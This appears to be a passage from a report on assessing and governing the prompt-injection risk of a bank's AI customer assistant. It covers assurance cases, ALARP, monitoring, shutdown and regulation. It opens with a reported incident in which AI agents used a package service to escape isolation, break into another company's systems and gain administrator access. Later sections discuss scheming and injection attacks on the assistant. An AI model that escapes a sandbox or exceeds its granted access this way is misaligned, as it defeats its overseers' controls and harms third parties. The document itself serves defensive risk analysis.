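They could still overlook a route. In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents were working in isolated environments with some of the models' own safeguards switched off. The environments blocked direct internet connections but let the agents download software packages through a shared service, which they used to reach the internet and communicate with one another. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster,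 although no outside attacker was directing them.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the restrictions in such incidents failed because the package service gave the agents more access than they needed and nothing checked the requests it made for them, not because capable models will escape any restrictions, as some people conclude. That argument is fair, and the bank's assistant is easier to contain because it can't run its own code. But the bank's worst-case estimate is reliable only if its list of routes is complete. For example, the assistant can communicate with the outside world if another system automatically emails chat transcripts to an outside contractor.

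### Approval by habit

Two of the redesigned abilities need a person's approval, which people often give without looking. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 users of AI agents before a study. Only three read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" to make the prompts go away. The sample is small, but reports of damage show a similar pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do.

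Better approval prompts could help with unclear requests. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products show only a one-line raw command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether the user can undo an action and asking for extra confirmation when they can't. The bank has already reduced the number of prompts by letting code decide small refunds.

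Staff who approve larger refunds all day may also stop reading the requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that an agent has more autonomy than its policy states if human approval is a formality. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. It also recommends testing reviewers with planted incorrect proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect.

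If the bank's staff missed 20 of 100 planted refunds, the bank could not treat their approval as a firm barrier. It would need a daily limit on staff-approved refunds too, and have to add that limit to its worst case.

### How much usefulness is lost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks and found that it lowered agents' completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Extending the protection across agents lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest models. Most failures happened because the privileged model had to commit to a program before receiving any data.

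The loss is larger when a task can't be planned in advance. Foerster and colleagues' screen-operating version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that only six of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the usual benchmark, require an agent to change its plan. It introduces 60 tasks that all do, many with helpful instructions along the way, such as a prompt to log in before checkout. CaMeL's usefulness dropped severely on these tasks. Almost all of the ten defences tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work.

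Other restrictions can reduce usefulness even more. *INFUSE* also tested Progent, which sets detailed permissions for each tool, and found a 64–75% drop on three of the four models measured, without a clear gain in security.

The bank would probably lose less than these figures suggest, because many of its customers' requests are simple. The privileged model can plan the refund of a named fee before it reads anything, but it can't plan the handling of a long complaint supported by several letters, where the next step depends on the letters' contents. The quarantined reader would reduce each letter to a few fields and lose much of the customer's explanation, so the bank would need to keep enough staff to handle these cases.

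## How is a deployment decision justified and kept under review?

The bank now has attack results for its model, a redesigned assistant, a daily limit on refunds and an unsolved problem with false advice. Its risk owner must decide whether all of this amounts to an acceptable system, and other people need to be able to check the reasoning. An assurance case is a way of writing that reasoning down. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use, and it has four parts:

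- The top claim is what the risk owner needs to believe before approving the system.
- The argument divides the top claim into smaller claims and explains why they are enough to establish it.
- The evidence supports the smallest claims. It may include test results, code reviews and experts' judgements.
- Defeaters are doubts that would undermine a claim if they turned out to be justified.

*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes eliminative argumentation, a method in which authors look for reasons to doubt a claim and try to eliminate them one at a time. Any doubts that remain are part of the residual risk, so the risk owner should see them before signing.

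### From nuclear plants to AI

Engineers call the document a safety case when it concerns safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal start of the practice to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. The practice later spread to offshore oil and gas, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to its support.

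Security engineers were slower to adopt the method. In *From Safety Cases to Security Cases*, Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly (2017) found promising experiments but no wide use, and judged that the differences between safety and security were not insurmountable. One difference is that an attacker, unlike a mechanical fault, looks for gaps in the argument. A security case must also cover events that a safety case could often ignore, such as a supplier putting malicious code in an update.

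AI researchers took up the idea in 2024, when *Safety Cases* sorted the arguments a developer could make into four groups. The developer can argue that the system cannot cause the harm, that controls would stop the harm, that the system is trustworthy, or that people can defer to another AI's judgment that it is safe. The bank's refund limit supports an argument about controls. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers said they aimed to justify deployments with safety cases showing that the risk of misuse is tolerably low.

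### A worked example about misuse

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out a full case for an imaginary AI assistant. The danger is that people with little expertise might use it to cause large-scale harm. The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds less expected harm than a fixed threshold. This is a shortened version of the argument:

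| Supporting claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The only serious danger is help for novices along one known route to harm | Experts' reading of tests of the model's abilities |
| Tests do not exaggerate how well the safeguards work | Testers are more skilled than novices, have at least the same resources and earn large payments for getting through |
| The expected harm will stay below the threshold for the next month | A model that turns the test results into an estimate of harm |
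| The developer will correct a rising risk within a month | Written policies |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Written policies, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them |

The developer measures how long testers need to get each harmful request past the safeguards. Account bans count as extra time, because a banned user has to open a new account. The developer then estimates:

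added harm = attempts per year × harm per success × (chance of success with the assistant − chance without it)

Suppose novices make 50 attempts a year, and an assistant without safeguards would raise their chance of success from 1% to 5%. That would add two successes a year. If getting past the safeguards takes so long that the chance rises only to 1.2%, the assistant adds one success every ten years. (These figures are invented.)

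Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month would be in time. One month is fast enough because the novices in their example need weeks or months to do any damage. A fraudster who deceives the bank's assistant needs only minutes, so the bank can copy the structure of the argument but not the one-month deadline. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem. They also call their estimate of harm a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, and much of the evidence in the case is expert opinion.

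### A case for a deployed model

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model it had already released. A model schemes when it secretly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The argument is that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and understand its own situation well enough, to cause severe harm by scheming. Tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities and so can't cause severe harm this way.

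Six outside reviewers examined the case, as reported by Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised its clear structure and Google DeepMind's decision to publish it, but found serious gaps:

- The case does not define severe harm, or make clear whether the "model" includes tools, memory and filters.
- The premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth is doubtful. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and nobody had hidden anything.
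- The tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on those tests, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in use.
- Google DeepMind listed some defeaters itself, but did not estimate the risk they posed or explain why it was acceptable.

The difference between doing badly on a test and lacking an ability in use matters most for the bank. Its testers can show that their own attacks failed, but the risk owner needs to know whether the attacks customers will face would also fail.

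Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the case had influenced the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise. If it was only an exercise, they held it to a stricter standard than it was meant to meet. They say the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not specific to Google DeepMind.

### How low is low enough?

A bank may still have a duty to reduce a risk that its assurance case shows is below the limit, if it could do so cheaply. British safety law, enforced by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), imposes such a duty on employers, who must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces this test to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An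 employer would have to spend £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people, but not to save five people from bruised knees.

ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a filter that removes unfamiliar phone numbers from the assistant's replies would cost the bank £60,000 a year and save customers an expected £40,000. An ordinary analysis would reject it. Under ALARP the bank should probably buy it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate. If the filter cost £4 million, the bank could refuse. HSE gives no fixed ratio, but the larger the risk, the more disproportionate the cost must be before the bank can refuse.

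In most cases nobody does this arithmetic. Inspectors compare an employer's controls with recognised good practice, and turn to first principles when the technology is new or the situation complex. A control doesn't become compulsory just because a few careful companies have adopted it. HSE also accepts that harm will sometimes occur even when an employer has done everything ALARP requires.

Many industries combine ALARP with fixed limits, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains. Above an upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the upper and lower limits, the organisation may go ahead only if the risk is ALARP. The upper limit prevents an organisation from arguing that a severe risk is acceptable because no affordable measure would reduce it.

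Lord Mance questioned the test's requirement of gross disproportion in a later case, *Baker*, according to SHP, a health and safety publication. The law concerns health and safety, so a bank that applied ALARP to fraud would be doing so voluntarily.

### When the hazard is an attacker

The £40,000 benefit of the filter depends on a guess about how many attacks will happen. An employer can use past accidents to estimate how often people will slip on stairs, but the number of attacks may jump as soon as one succeeds.

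Britain's Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 will require many venues to prepare for an attack, though its duties can't begin before April 2027. Under the Home Office's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 Statutory Guidance* (2026), the people in charge of a venue assume that an attack could happen anywhere, rather than estimating how likely one is there. They then ask which reasonably practicable steps would reduce physical harm if an attack happened, weighing that benefit against cost, time and difficulty and taking account of the money and staff they have. A restaurant, for example, might plan how to use its existing locks and shutters to keep an attacker out. Larger venues will also have to take reasonably practicable steps to make themselves less vulnerable.

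The bank could apply the same reasoning to the filter. If a working attack would cost customers £3 million before anyone stopped it, and the filter would cut that to £300,000, then £60,000 a year for the filter looks cheap. But a bank can always imagine a worse attack, and so justify almost any expense. A sensible compromise is to ignore the likelihood of an attack when choosing basic protections, and to estimate it roughly when a further control would be expensive or make the assistant much less useful.

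Good practice also goes out of date faster when attackers adapt, so a filter that was adequate last year may not be adequate now.

### A short case for the bank's assistant

The bank's top claim might be that the redesigned assistant can serve personal customers until 30 June while keeping harm within the bank's risk tolerance. A full case would also need claims about account data and contact details, but two claims are enough to show how the evidence differs between them. The test results in this example are invented.

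| | Refund claim | Advice claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant can't refund more than £5,000 in a day, even if an attacker controls the model | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks make the assistant give a customer a fraudster's contact details |
| Argument | Every refund passes through code that keeps a running total and refuses any refund that would exceed the limit | None of 3,000 independent attacks succeeded, which puts the 95% upper limit at about 0.1% |
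| Evidence | The code itself, a check of every route to the payment system, and test requests just below and above the limit | Test records, a sample of replies checked by people, and the share of planted weaknesses that the testers found |
| Defeaters | The model can reach payments another way; two refunds arrive together and both use the old total; someone raises the limit | Attackers find a technique nobody tried; the 3,000 attacks were too alike; the judge missed some successes; the provider changes the model |

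The advice claim is much weaker than the refund claim. An engineer can settle each doubt about the refund claim by inspecting the code and permissions, or by sending a hundred refund requests at once, and she can make the claim true by fixing any faults she finds. More testing can reduce some doubts about the advice claim, but it cannot rule out attacks that use techniques not yet invented.

Even if the advice claim is true, customers could still be unprotected, because an attacker who found a wording that worked reliably would reuse it. The weak claim also has the higher stakes, since it concerns people's savings, while the strong one concerns a loss of £5,000 a day. Averaging the two into a single confidence score would hide this problem, because the top claim fails if either of them does.

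The bank can rely less on the advice claim by changing the assistant. For example, ordinary code could show the bank's real phone number beside every conversation, with a warning never to move money on the assistant's advice. A compromised model couldn't remove the warning, though some customers would ignore it. The risk owner would then have to accept the remaining risk, and the case should state plainly that testing has not ruled it out.

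### Cases that justify a decision already made

Safety engineers call it "paper safety" when a safety case merely rubber-stamps a system. Feakins and colleagues worry that AI safety cases may do the same, because developers tend to write them after building the model and to base them on tests that found nothing wrong. Engineers who call an aircraft safe point to the choices they made throughout its design to prevent a crash, as well as to tests in which it didn't crash.

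Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for their effect on people's thinking and argued that developers should focus on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence from the start of development until the system is retired. Both could be right, since a team that starts writing its safety case a week before launch has little reason to look for evidence against launching.

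The remedy is to start early and keep a log of hazards and the team's response to each. The bank could write its refund and advice claims before choosing a model, and record every design change made in response to a doubt. The risk owner should be suspicious of a finished case that never led to any change.

Another remedy is to have outsiders attack the argument. Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's case by trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and wrote three counter-cases setting out the strongest arguments against relying on it. A single round of review, without a reply from the company, took about four person-months, which is slow when providers release new models every few weeks. A bank could reduce the burden by reviewing the whole case once and then only the claims that a change affects. Language models can also suggest defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment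 with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* cites a comparison in which their output was relatively good but still needed human intervention for critical systems.

A thorough case for deployment is of little use if nobody knows who may reject it, so clear authority matters as much as the quality of the argument. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses the safety practices of AI companies, found that the frameworks of leading developers sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

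### Confidence that nobody can measure

A single confidence figure for the top claim, such as the 95% a risk owner may want, is hard to calculate reliably. If the claim depends on ten smaller claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. But the smaller claims are rarely independent, since one mistaken assumption about the model could undermine several at once, and the 95% figures are usually guesses.

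Barrett and colleagues chose not to publish probabilities because they would have been highly subjective and many of the tests overlapped. They instead rated the evidence on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. Two members of the team found the exercise more useful than its results.

They recommend asking developers which parts of a case are weakest, after the reviewers have formed their own view. They also want someone to assess, communicate and accept the risk from each remaining doubt. At the bank, the risk owner would sign a list of specific doubts instead of a percentage. Such a list is harder to compare with a risk tolerance, but staff can use it to see what to watch for after the launch.

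### Events that should reopen the decision

Singh shows that a single certification cannot rule out attacks that begin after it. The bank must therefore be able to withdraw the approval. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a case state how long it is valid and which observations would make it invalid. The bank can write both into the approval.

| Event | What it could undermine | What the bank should do |
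|---|---|---|
| The provider changes the model, or the fallback model behind it | The advice claim, but not the refund claim | Repeat the attack tests before customers use the new version |
| The bank adds a tool or raises a limit | The worst case, even if the model is unchanged | Recalculate the worst case and add a claim for the new ability |
| The assistant starts reading a new data source | The assumption about who can put text in front of the model | Find out who can write to the source, and attack through it |
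| Someone publishes a new attack | Every claim that depends on earlier tests | Try the attack and switch off the affected ability if it works |
| A customer suffers a loss, or monitoring stops working | The estimate of harm, or the evidence that it remains low | Pause the affected ability until someone explains the cause |

A deployment review should also consider attacks on other companies. In NIST's June 2026 announcement of his proof about the limits of guardrails, Apostol Vassilev warns that attackers who find a weakness in one company's system soon exploit it in others. A bank that shares a model with thousands of other deployers should treat their incidents as warnings about its own assistant.

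Each review should compare the new version with the original limit, not just with the version before it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that many AI developers judge risk relative to a baseline, and that a shifting baseline can let the absolute risk rise unnoticed. If the bank accepted a 5% increase in expected losses with each of 15 updates, those losses would roughly double without any single update looking serious.

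### Continuous authorisation

Under continuous authorisation, an approval lasts only as long as fresh evidence supports it. The US federal process lets an agency replace an expiry date with regular reviews if its monitoring is good enough. A bank could go further and link the approval to specific measurements. For instance, it might attack a copy of the assistant every night and pause any ability that an attack succeeds against. The approval should also lapse if the tests stop running, because a broken test would otherwise look the same as a clean result.

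Clymer and colleagues would let testers spend months looking for new attacks, search the internet and even buy jailbreaks on the dark web. Repeating the same attacks every night would mainly show that old attacks still fail. In their hypothetical example, the developer improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access before the estimated risk crosses the threshold.

How quickly the bank must respond depends on how fast the harm grows:

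customers harmed = customers harmed per hour × hours until the attack stops

If a working attack harms 50 customers an hour, a bank that notices after two hours and takes another hour to act will have 150 victims. A bank that took the 30 days in Clymer and colleagues' example would have 36,000. The time to stop an attack includes finding someone with the authority to act, which can be the longest part at night or on a weekend.

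### Staged release

The bank can limit the harm from its own mistakes by releasing the assistant in stages. It might begin with 1,000 employees, then move to 25,000 customers with a £500 daily limit on refunds, and finally open the service to everyone with the £5,000 limit. Before each step, the risk owner would check the losses, the unexplained alerts and whether staff had practised switching the assistant off.

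A small release gives good evidence about accidental errors, because the first customers ask roughly what later ones will ask. It gives weaker evidence about attacks, because criminals have little reason to study an assistant that serves 25,000 people, and one who finds a weakness may wait to exploit it until the assistant serves millions. Clymer and colleagues note that safeguards can become less effective after release simply because more people are looking for ways around them. The bank should therefore not remove its limits just because a trial was quiet, and it should keep paying testers to attack the assistant at every stage.

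### What monitoring misses

Monitoring misses some attacks, and the bank can estimate what share by planting attacks on test accounts in the live service. If staff and software catch 60 of 100 planted attacks and detect seven real ones in a month, about 12 real attacks probably occurred. The true number could be higher, because criminals may hide their attacks better than the bank's testers do.

Some harm triggers no alert. A customer who follows false advice from the assistant and rings a fraudster may report the loss weeks later without mentioning the assistant. The bank could ask every fraud victim whether they had used the assistant, and search the logs for others who received the same advice. The bank would have to keep conversations long enough to do this, which creates another store of sensitive data to protect.

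### Switching the assistant off

Leading AI developers have policies that set conditions for halting deployment when their safeguards are inadequate, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The bank can also turn off individual abilities, because its assistant's abilities are separate. It could stop the assistant from issuing refunds or reading documents, return to an earlier model, or send every customer to human staff. The switches for these measures should be in ordinary code outside the model, so that a compromised assistant can't interfere with them.

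Making the system easy to shut down creates two problems. Attackers could set off alarms deliberately to deny customers the service, and staff who have caused one expensive false alarm may hesitate the next time. Both problems are less serious if staff can switch off a single ability instead of the whole system. The bank also needs to rehearse a full shutdown with real staff on the phones, because the switch gives no protection if using it would be too disruptive.

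Stopping the assistant should be easier than restarting it. Any duty manager could be allowed to pause it, but only the risk owner could approve a restart, after reading what went wrong and which claim in the case had failed. The project team should not decide alone whether the assistant is safe to restart, because it has the most to gain from a quick return.

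## What do laws, standards and government agencies require?

Most laws and standards require someone to set risk criteria, judge the system against them and keep a record, but none specifies how much prompt-injection risk is acceptable for the bank. The clearest limit on what an AI agent should do comes from voluntary guidance.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to reduce its risks until both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable. Article 15 requires the system to resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses, with protections that suit the circumstances. Neither article defines how much risk is acceptable.

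Under the Act, a provider is whoever puts an AI system on the market or into service under their own name. The bank would therefore be the provider of its assistant, even though another company supplies the model. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that a provider's location makes no difference. A British bank that offered the assistant to customers in Ireland would have to comply.

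The European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the law firm VdA, the duties will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028.

Even then, they probably won't cover any of the bank's three AI components. The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses leaves out customer support. It also exempts fraud detection, and face matching that only confirms someone is who they claim to be. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component, but the Omnibus excludes systems meant only for purposes such as user assistance or convenience. The assistant would become high-risk if the bank used it to assess who could afford a loan, because the Act lists assessing people's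 creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

For now, the bank's main duty under the Act is to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI. A commentary on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, lists chatbots among the systems with such transparency duties.

The Omnibus sets a more specific test for AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. It bans these systems from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The ban can cover a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get round them in foreseeable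 ways. The provider must also correct misuse that people report.

Lawmakers could write a similar test for prompt injection. People could still argue about what "sufficiently" means, but an inspector could check whether the bank had kept its defences up to date and tested them against people trying to evade them.

Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models can also follow an EU code of practice. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the European Commission's digital department (DG CNECT), explains that the code requires them to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The bank may learn from this who answers for risk at its model provider. It still needs its own approval, because the code covers systemic risks rather than risks to one bank's customers.

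### The standards behind the AI Act

A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. The Commission requests these standards from European standards bodies and lists the finished ones in the EU's Official Journal. It listed the first one for the Act, on quality management, in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Two drafts from May 2026 deal more directly with residual risk.

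CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, covering both individual residual risks and the overall residual risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The draft covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and isn't intended for managing risks to the organisation, so a bank couldn't meet it by showing that its own losses were small. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's catalogue entry, lists the German edition as withdrawn, so providers should be cautious about building a process around the draft's current wording.

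The second draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), supports the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 and includes clauses on risk acceptance and on acceptance criteria for tests. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* says the draft offers "objective criteria" for deciding whether a safeguard adequately achieves a particular goal. These criteria could help a tester more than Article 15 does. But the draft has about 11 pages on measures against problems such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples, and no more than about a page on threats to generative models.

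These standards will strongly influence what counts as acceptable in practice, so it matters who writes them and how. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make their development more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Is prompt injection a "known exploitable vulnerability"?

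The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to a pass-or-fail test. From 11 December 2027, companies that supply software or connected devices in the EU must release them without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The rule applies to the manufacturer, which for a banking app would normally be the bank.

An app that customers install is probably a product under this law. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* says that the rules also cover cloud services that support a product's functions, which could include the assistant's software on the bank's servers. It is less clear whether they cover a model hosted by an outside company, because the law covers remote processing only if the manufacturer developed it or was responsible for its development.

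The law defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability counts as exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical operating conditions. The law doesn't mention prompt injection, but "susceptibility" describes the problem well, and David C calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability. Taken literally, the law could stop companies from putting any current language model into an app, which lawmakers probably didn't intend.

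A more workable interpretation is that exploitability depends on what an attacker can do in the finished product. The wording about practical operating conditions supports this, as does applying the rule on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment. In the bank's original design, a fake invoice could lead the assistant to change a customer's phone number. Once a tester had demonstrated this, the bank would have known about an exploitable vulnerability and should not have released the app.

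In the redesigned assistant, the same invoice can at worst produce a wrong document type, date or amount. The model is as easy to mislead as before, but the bank can reasonably argue that it has removed the exploitable vulnerability. Its argument would be weaker for false advice. If testers find a message that makes the assistant recommend a fraudster's phone number, the bank can block that message, but it knows that another wording may work.

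Since 11 September 2026, the law has also required manufacturers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The bank should therefore decide before launch which successful injections it would report, because 24 hours leaves little time to debate whether an injection is a vulnerability.

Detailed standards are still being developed. The first, published on 18 November 2026, sets general principles for managing a product's cybersecurity. The Commission expects more than 30 in total, and *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reported that 17 of them entered an approval process in August.

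### ETSI's baseline for AI security

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) also has a voluntary standard specifically for AI security, EN 304 223. ETSI published it in December 2025 as the successor to TS 104 223, a technical specification from April of that year. The standard covers developers, who create or adapt AI systems, and system operators, who put them into use. The bank would probably be both.

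Under the ETSI standard, operators must apply controls in line with their own risk tolerance and may take cost into account. ETSI warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after they apply these controls. The standard therefore sets no limit for the bank, but the warning implies that a tolerance written for ordinary software may be hard to meet.

ETSI is stricter about disclosing the remaining risk. A developer that can't resolve a security threat must tell the operator, who must tell the users. The bank would have to explain to customers that hidden text in a document can mislead the assistant. Customers would then know something about a risk the bank has accepted on their behalf, but they have a real choice only if they can get the same help from a person.

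Several other provisions are easy for an assessor to check:

- The operator must test the system before deployment, and should use independent testers with relevant skills.
- The system may have only the permissions it needs on other systems, and someone must assess the risk of granting them.
- Developers and operators must repeat evaluations on any released model they intend to use.
- Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again.

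ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026) refers to a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to check conformity. An assessor could confirm that the bank had carried out its tests, but the main standard doesn't specify which results are good enough. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes an accompanying guide that covers specific cases, including a company's customer chatbot and a fraud-detection system.

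### Guidance from the cyber agencies

On 1 May 2026, six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). They were the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by ASD's ACSC, is advice and not law. It recommends that organisations "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Until security practices, testing methods and standards mature, it advises organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

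One of the guidance's hypothetical incidents involves a customer support agent that can retrieve account information. The company adds another supplier's scheduling tool without properly reviewing its access. An attacker compromises the tool, and the agent keeps relying on permissions it checked only at start-up. The attacker can then misuse account functions and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The bank's redesign addresses part of this problem by giving each session a credential for one account, but the bank would also need to check permission for every request.

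The test in David C's advice for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is instead whether the system's security can tolerate the remaining risk. This test can allow a sensitive task if the surrounding code limits the harm enough, whereas the six agencies' limit, taken literally, does not.

The bank's original assistant fails both tests, because one document could lead to the loss of an account. The redesigned version is harder to judge.

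| What the assistant does | Is it low-risk and non-sensitive? | Can the bank reverse a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds a fee of up to £50 | Arguably, since the loss is small and capped each day | Usually, by correcting the account |
| Looks up account data | No, because balances and payments are private | No, once someone else has seen them |
| Updates a postal address after a fresh login | No, because bank letters contain private information | Only until a letter goes to the wrong address |
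| Answers questions about suspicious messages | No, because a customer may act on false advice | Often not, once the customer has sent money to a fraudster |

On a strict reading of the guidance, the bank should remove everything except the small refunds. Other parts are less strict. The agencies warn against giving agents "broad or unrestricted access" to sensitive data, which suggests that narrow access may be acceptable. They also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk tasks. They want system designers to decide when an agent needs approval, based on each action's impact, likelihood and reversibility.

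The guidance therefore makes more sense as a limit on what an agent may do alone. The bank can defend the account lookups because ordinary code restricts them to the logged-in customer's data, which the customer can already see in the app. It can defend the address change because the customer enters and approves the address outside the chat.

Neither argument helps with false advice. David C's test would require the risk owner to decide that the bank and its customers could tolerate the remaining chance of someone losing their savings. To meet the agencies' test, the bank would probably need to pass questions about possible scams to staff or answer them with prewritten text. The assistant would then be less useful in the cases where a wrong answer does most harm, a trade-off the agencies recommend.

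### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is developing control overlays for AI, which adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of system. In October 2026, NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, following an executive order that told US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Despite the name, the overlays cover ordinary assistants and predictive models.

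NIST (2026) planned to issue the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. On 20 October, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only a concept paper and an annotated outline. The outline covers predictive AI, which includes the bank's fraud classifier. NIST plans to cover generative AI next and agents last, so a bank with an agentic assistant will wait longest.

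The outline suggests that the finished overlays will help the bank choose safeguards but not decide whether to go live. It proposes controls such as giving a system the least access it needs, testing it with simulated attacks and making it fail safely. NIST assumes that the organisation already has a process for managing risk and has applied the standard controls for a moderate-impact system. A private bank can use the overlays voluntarily.

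NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general guide to managing cyber risk, to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and held a workshop on it in January 2026. The draft helps organisations set priorities but, like the framework, lets them decide how much risk to tolerate.

### What a bank supervisor expects

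Financial supervision may affect the assistant sooner than the AI Act. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, set out its expectations in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). The principles took effect in May 2024 and apply to UK banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. They are not legal rules, but a bank that ignores them can expect questions from its supervisor.

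The PRA defines a model broadly enough to include methods that turn qualitative inputs into qualitative outputs. The fraud classifier clearly meets this definition, and a language model probably does too. The board must set the bank's model risk appetite, and a named senior manager is responsible for the overall framework. People independent of the developers must validate each model, and they must examine more important or complex models more closely. If a model performs poorly, the bank should restrict its use or compensate for its errors.

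These principles give the bank a good structure for the decision, including someone with the authority to reject the model, but they don't set a maximum rate of successful attacks. Under them, a bank should also satisfy itself that a supplier's model has been validated to the bank's own standard. That is difficult when the supplier keeps the model's training data and internal workings secret, so the bank has to rely more on testing its own use of the model.

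Banks in the EU must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. It makes a bank's management responsible for technology risk and requires the bank to set a tolerance for that risk, but lets the bank choose the level. The law covers the assistant whether or not the assistant is high-risk under the AI Act.

The table compares the main instruments from the bank's point of view.

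| Instrument | Does it bind the bank? | When does it apply? | What test does it offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Only if the assistant takes on a high-risk use in the EU | From 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems | The provider must judge the residual risk acceptable |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably, if it supplies the app in the EU | From 11 December 2027, with reporting since September 2026 | No known exploitable vulnerabilities |
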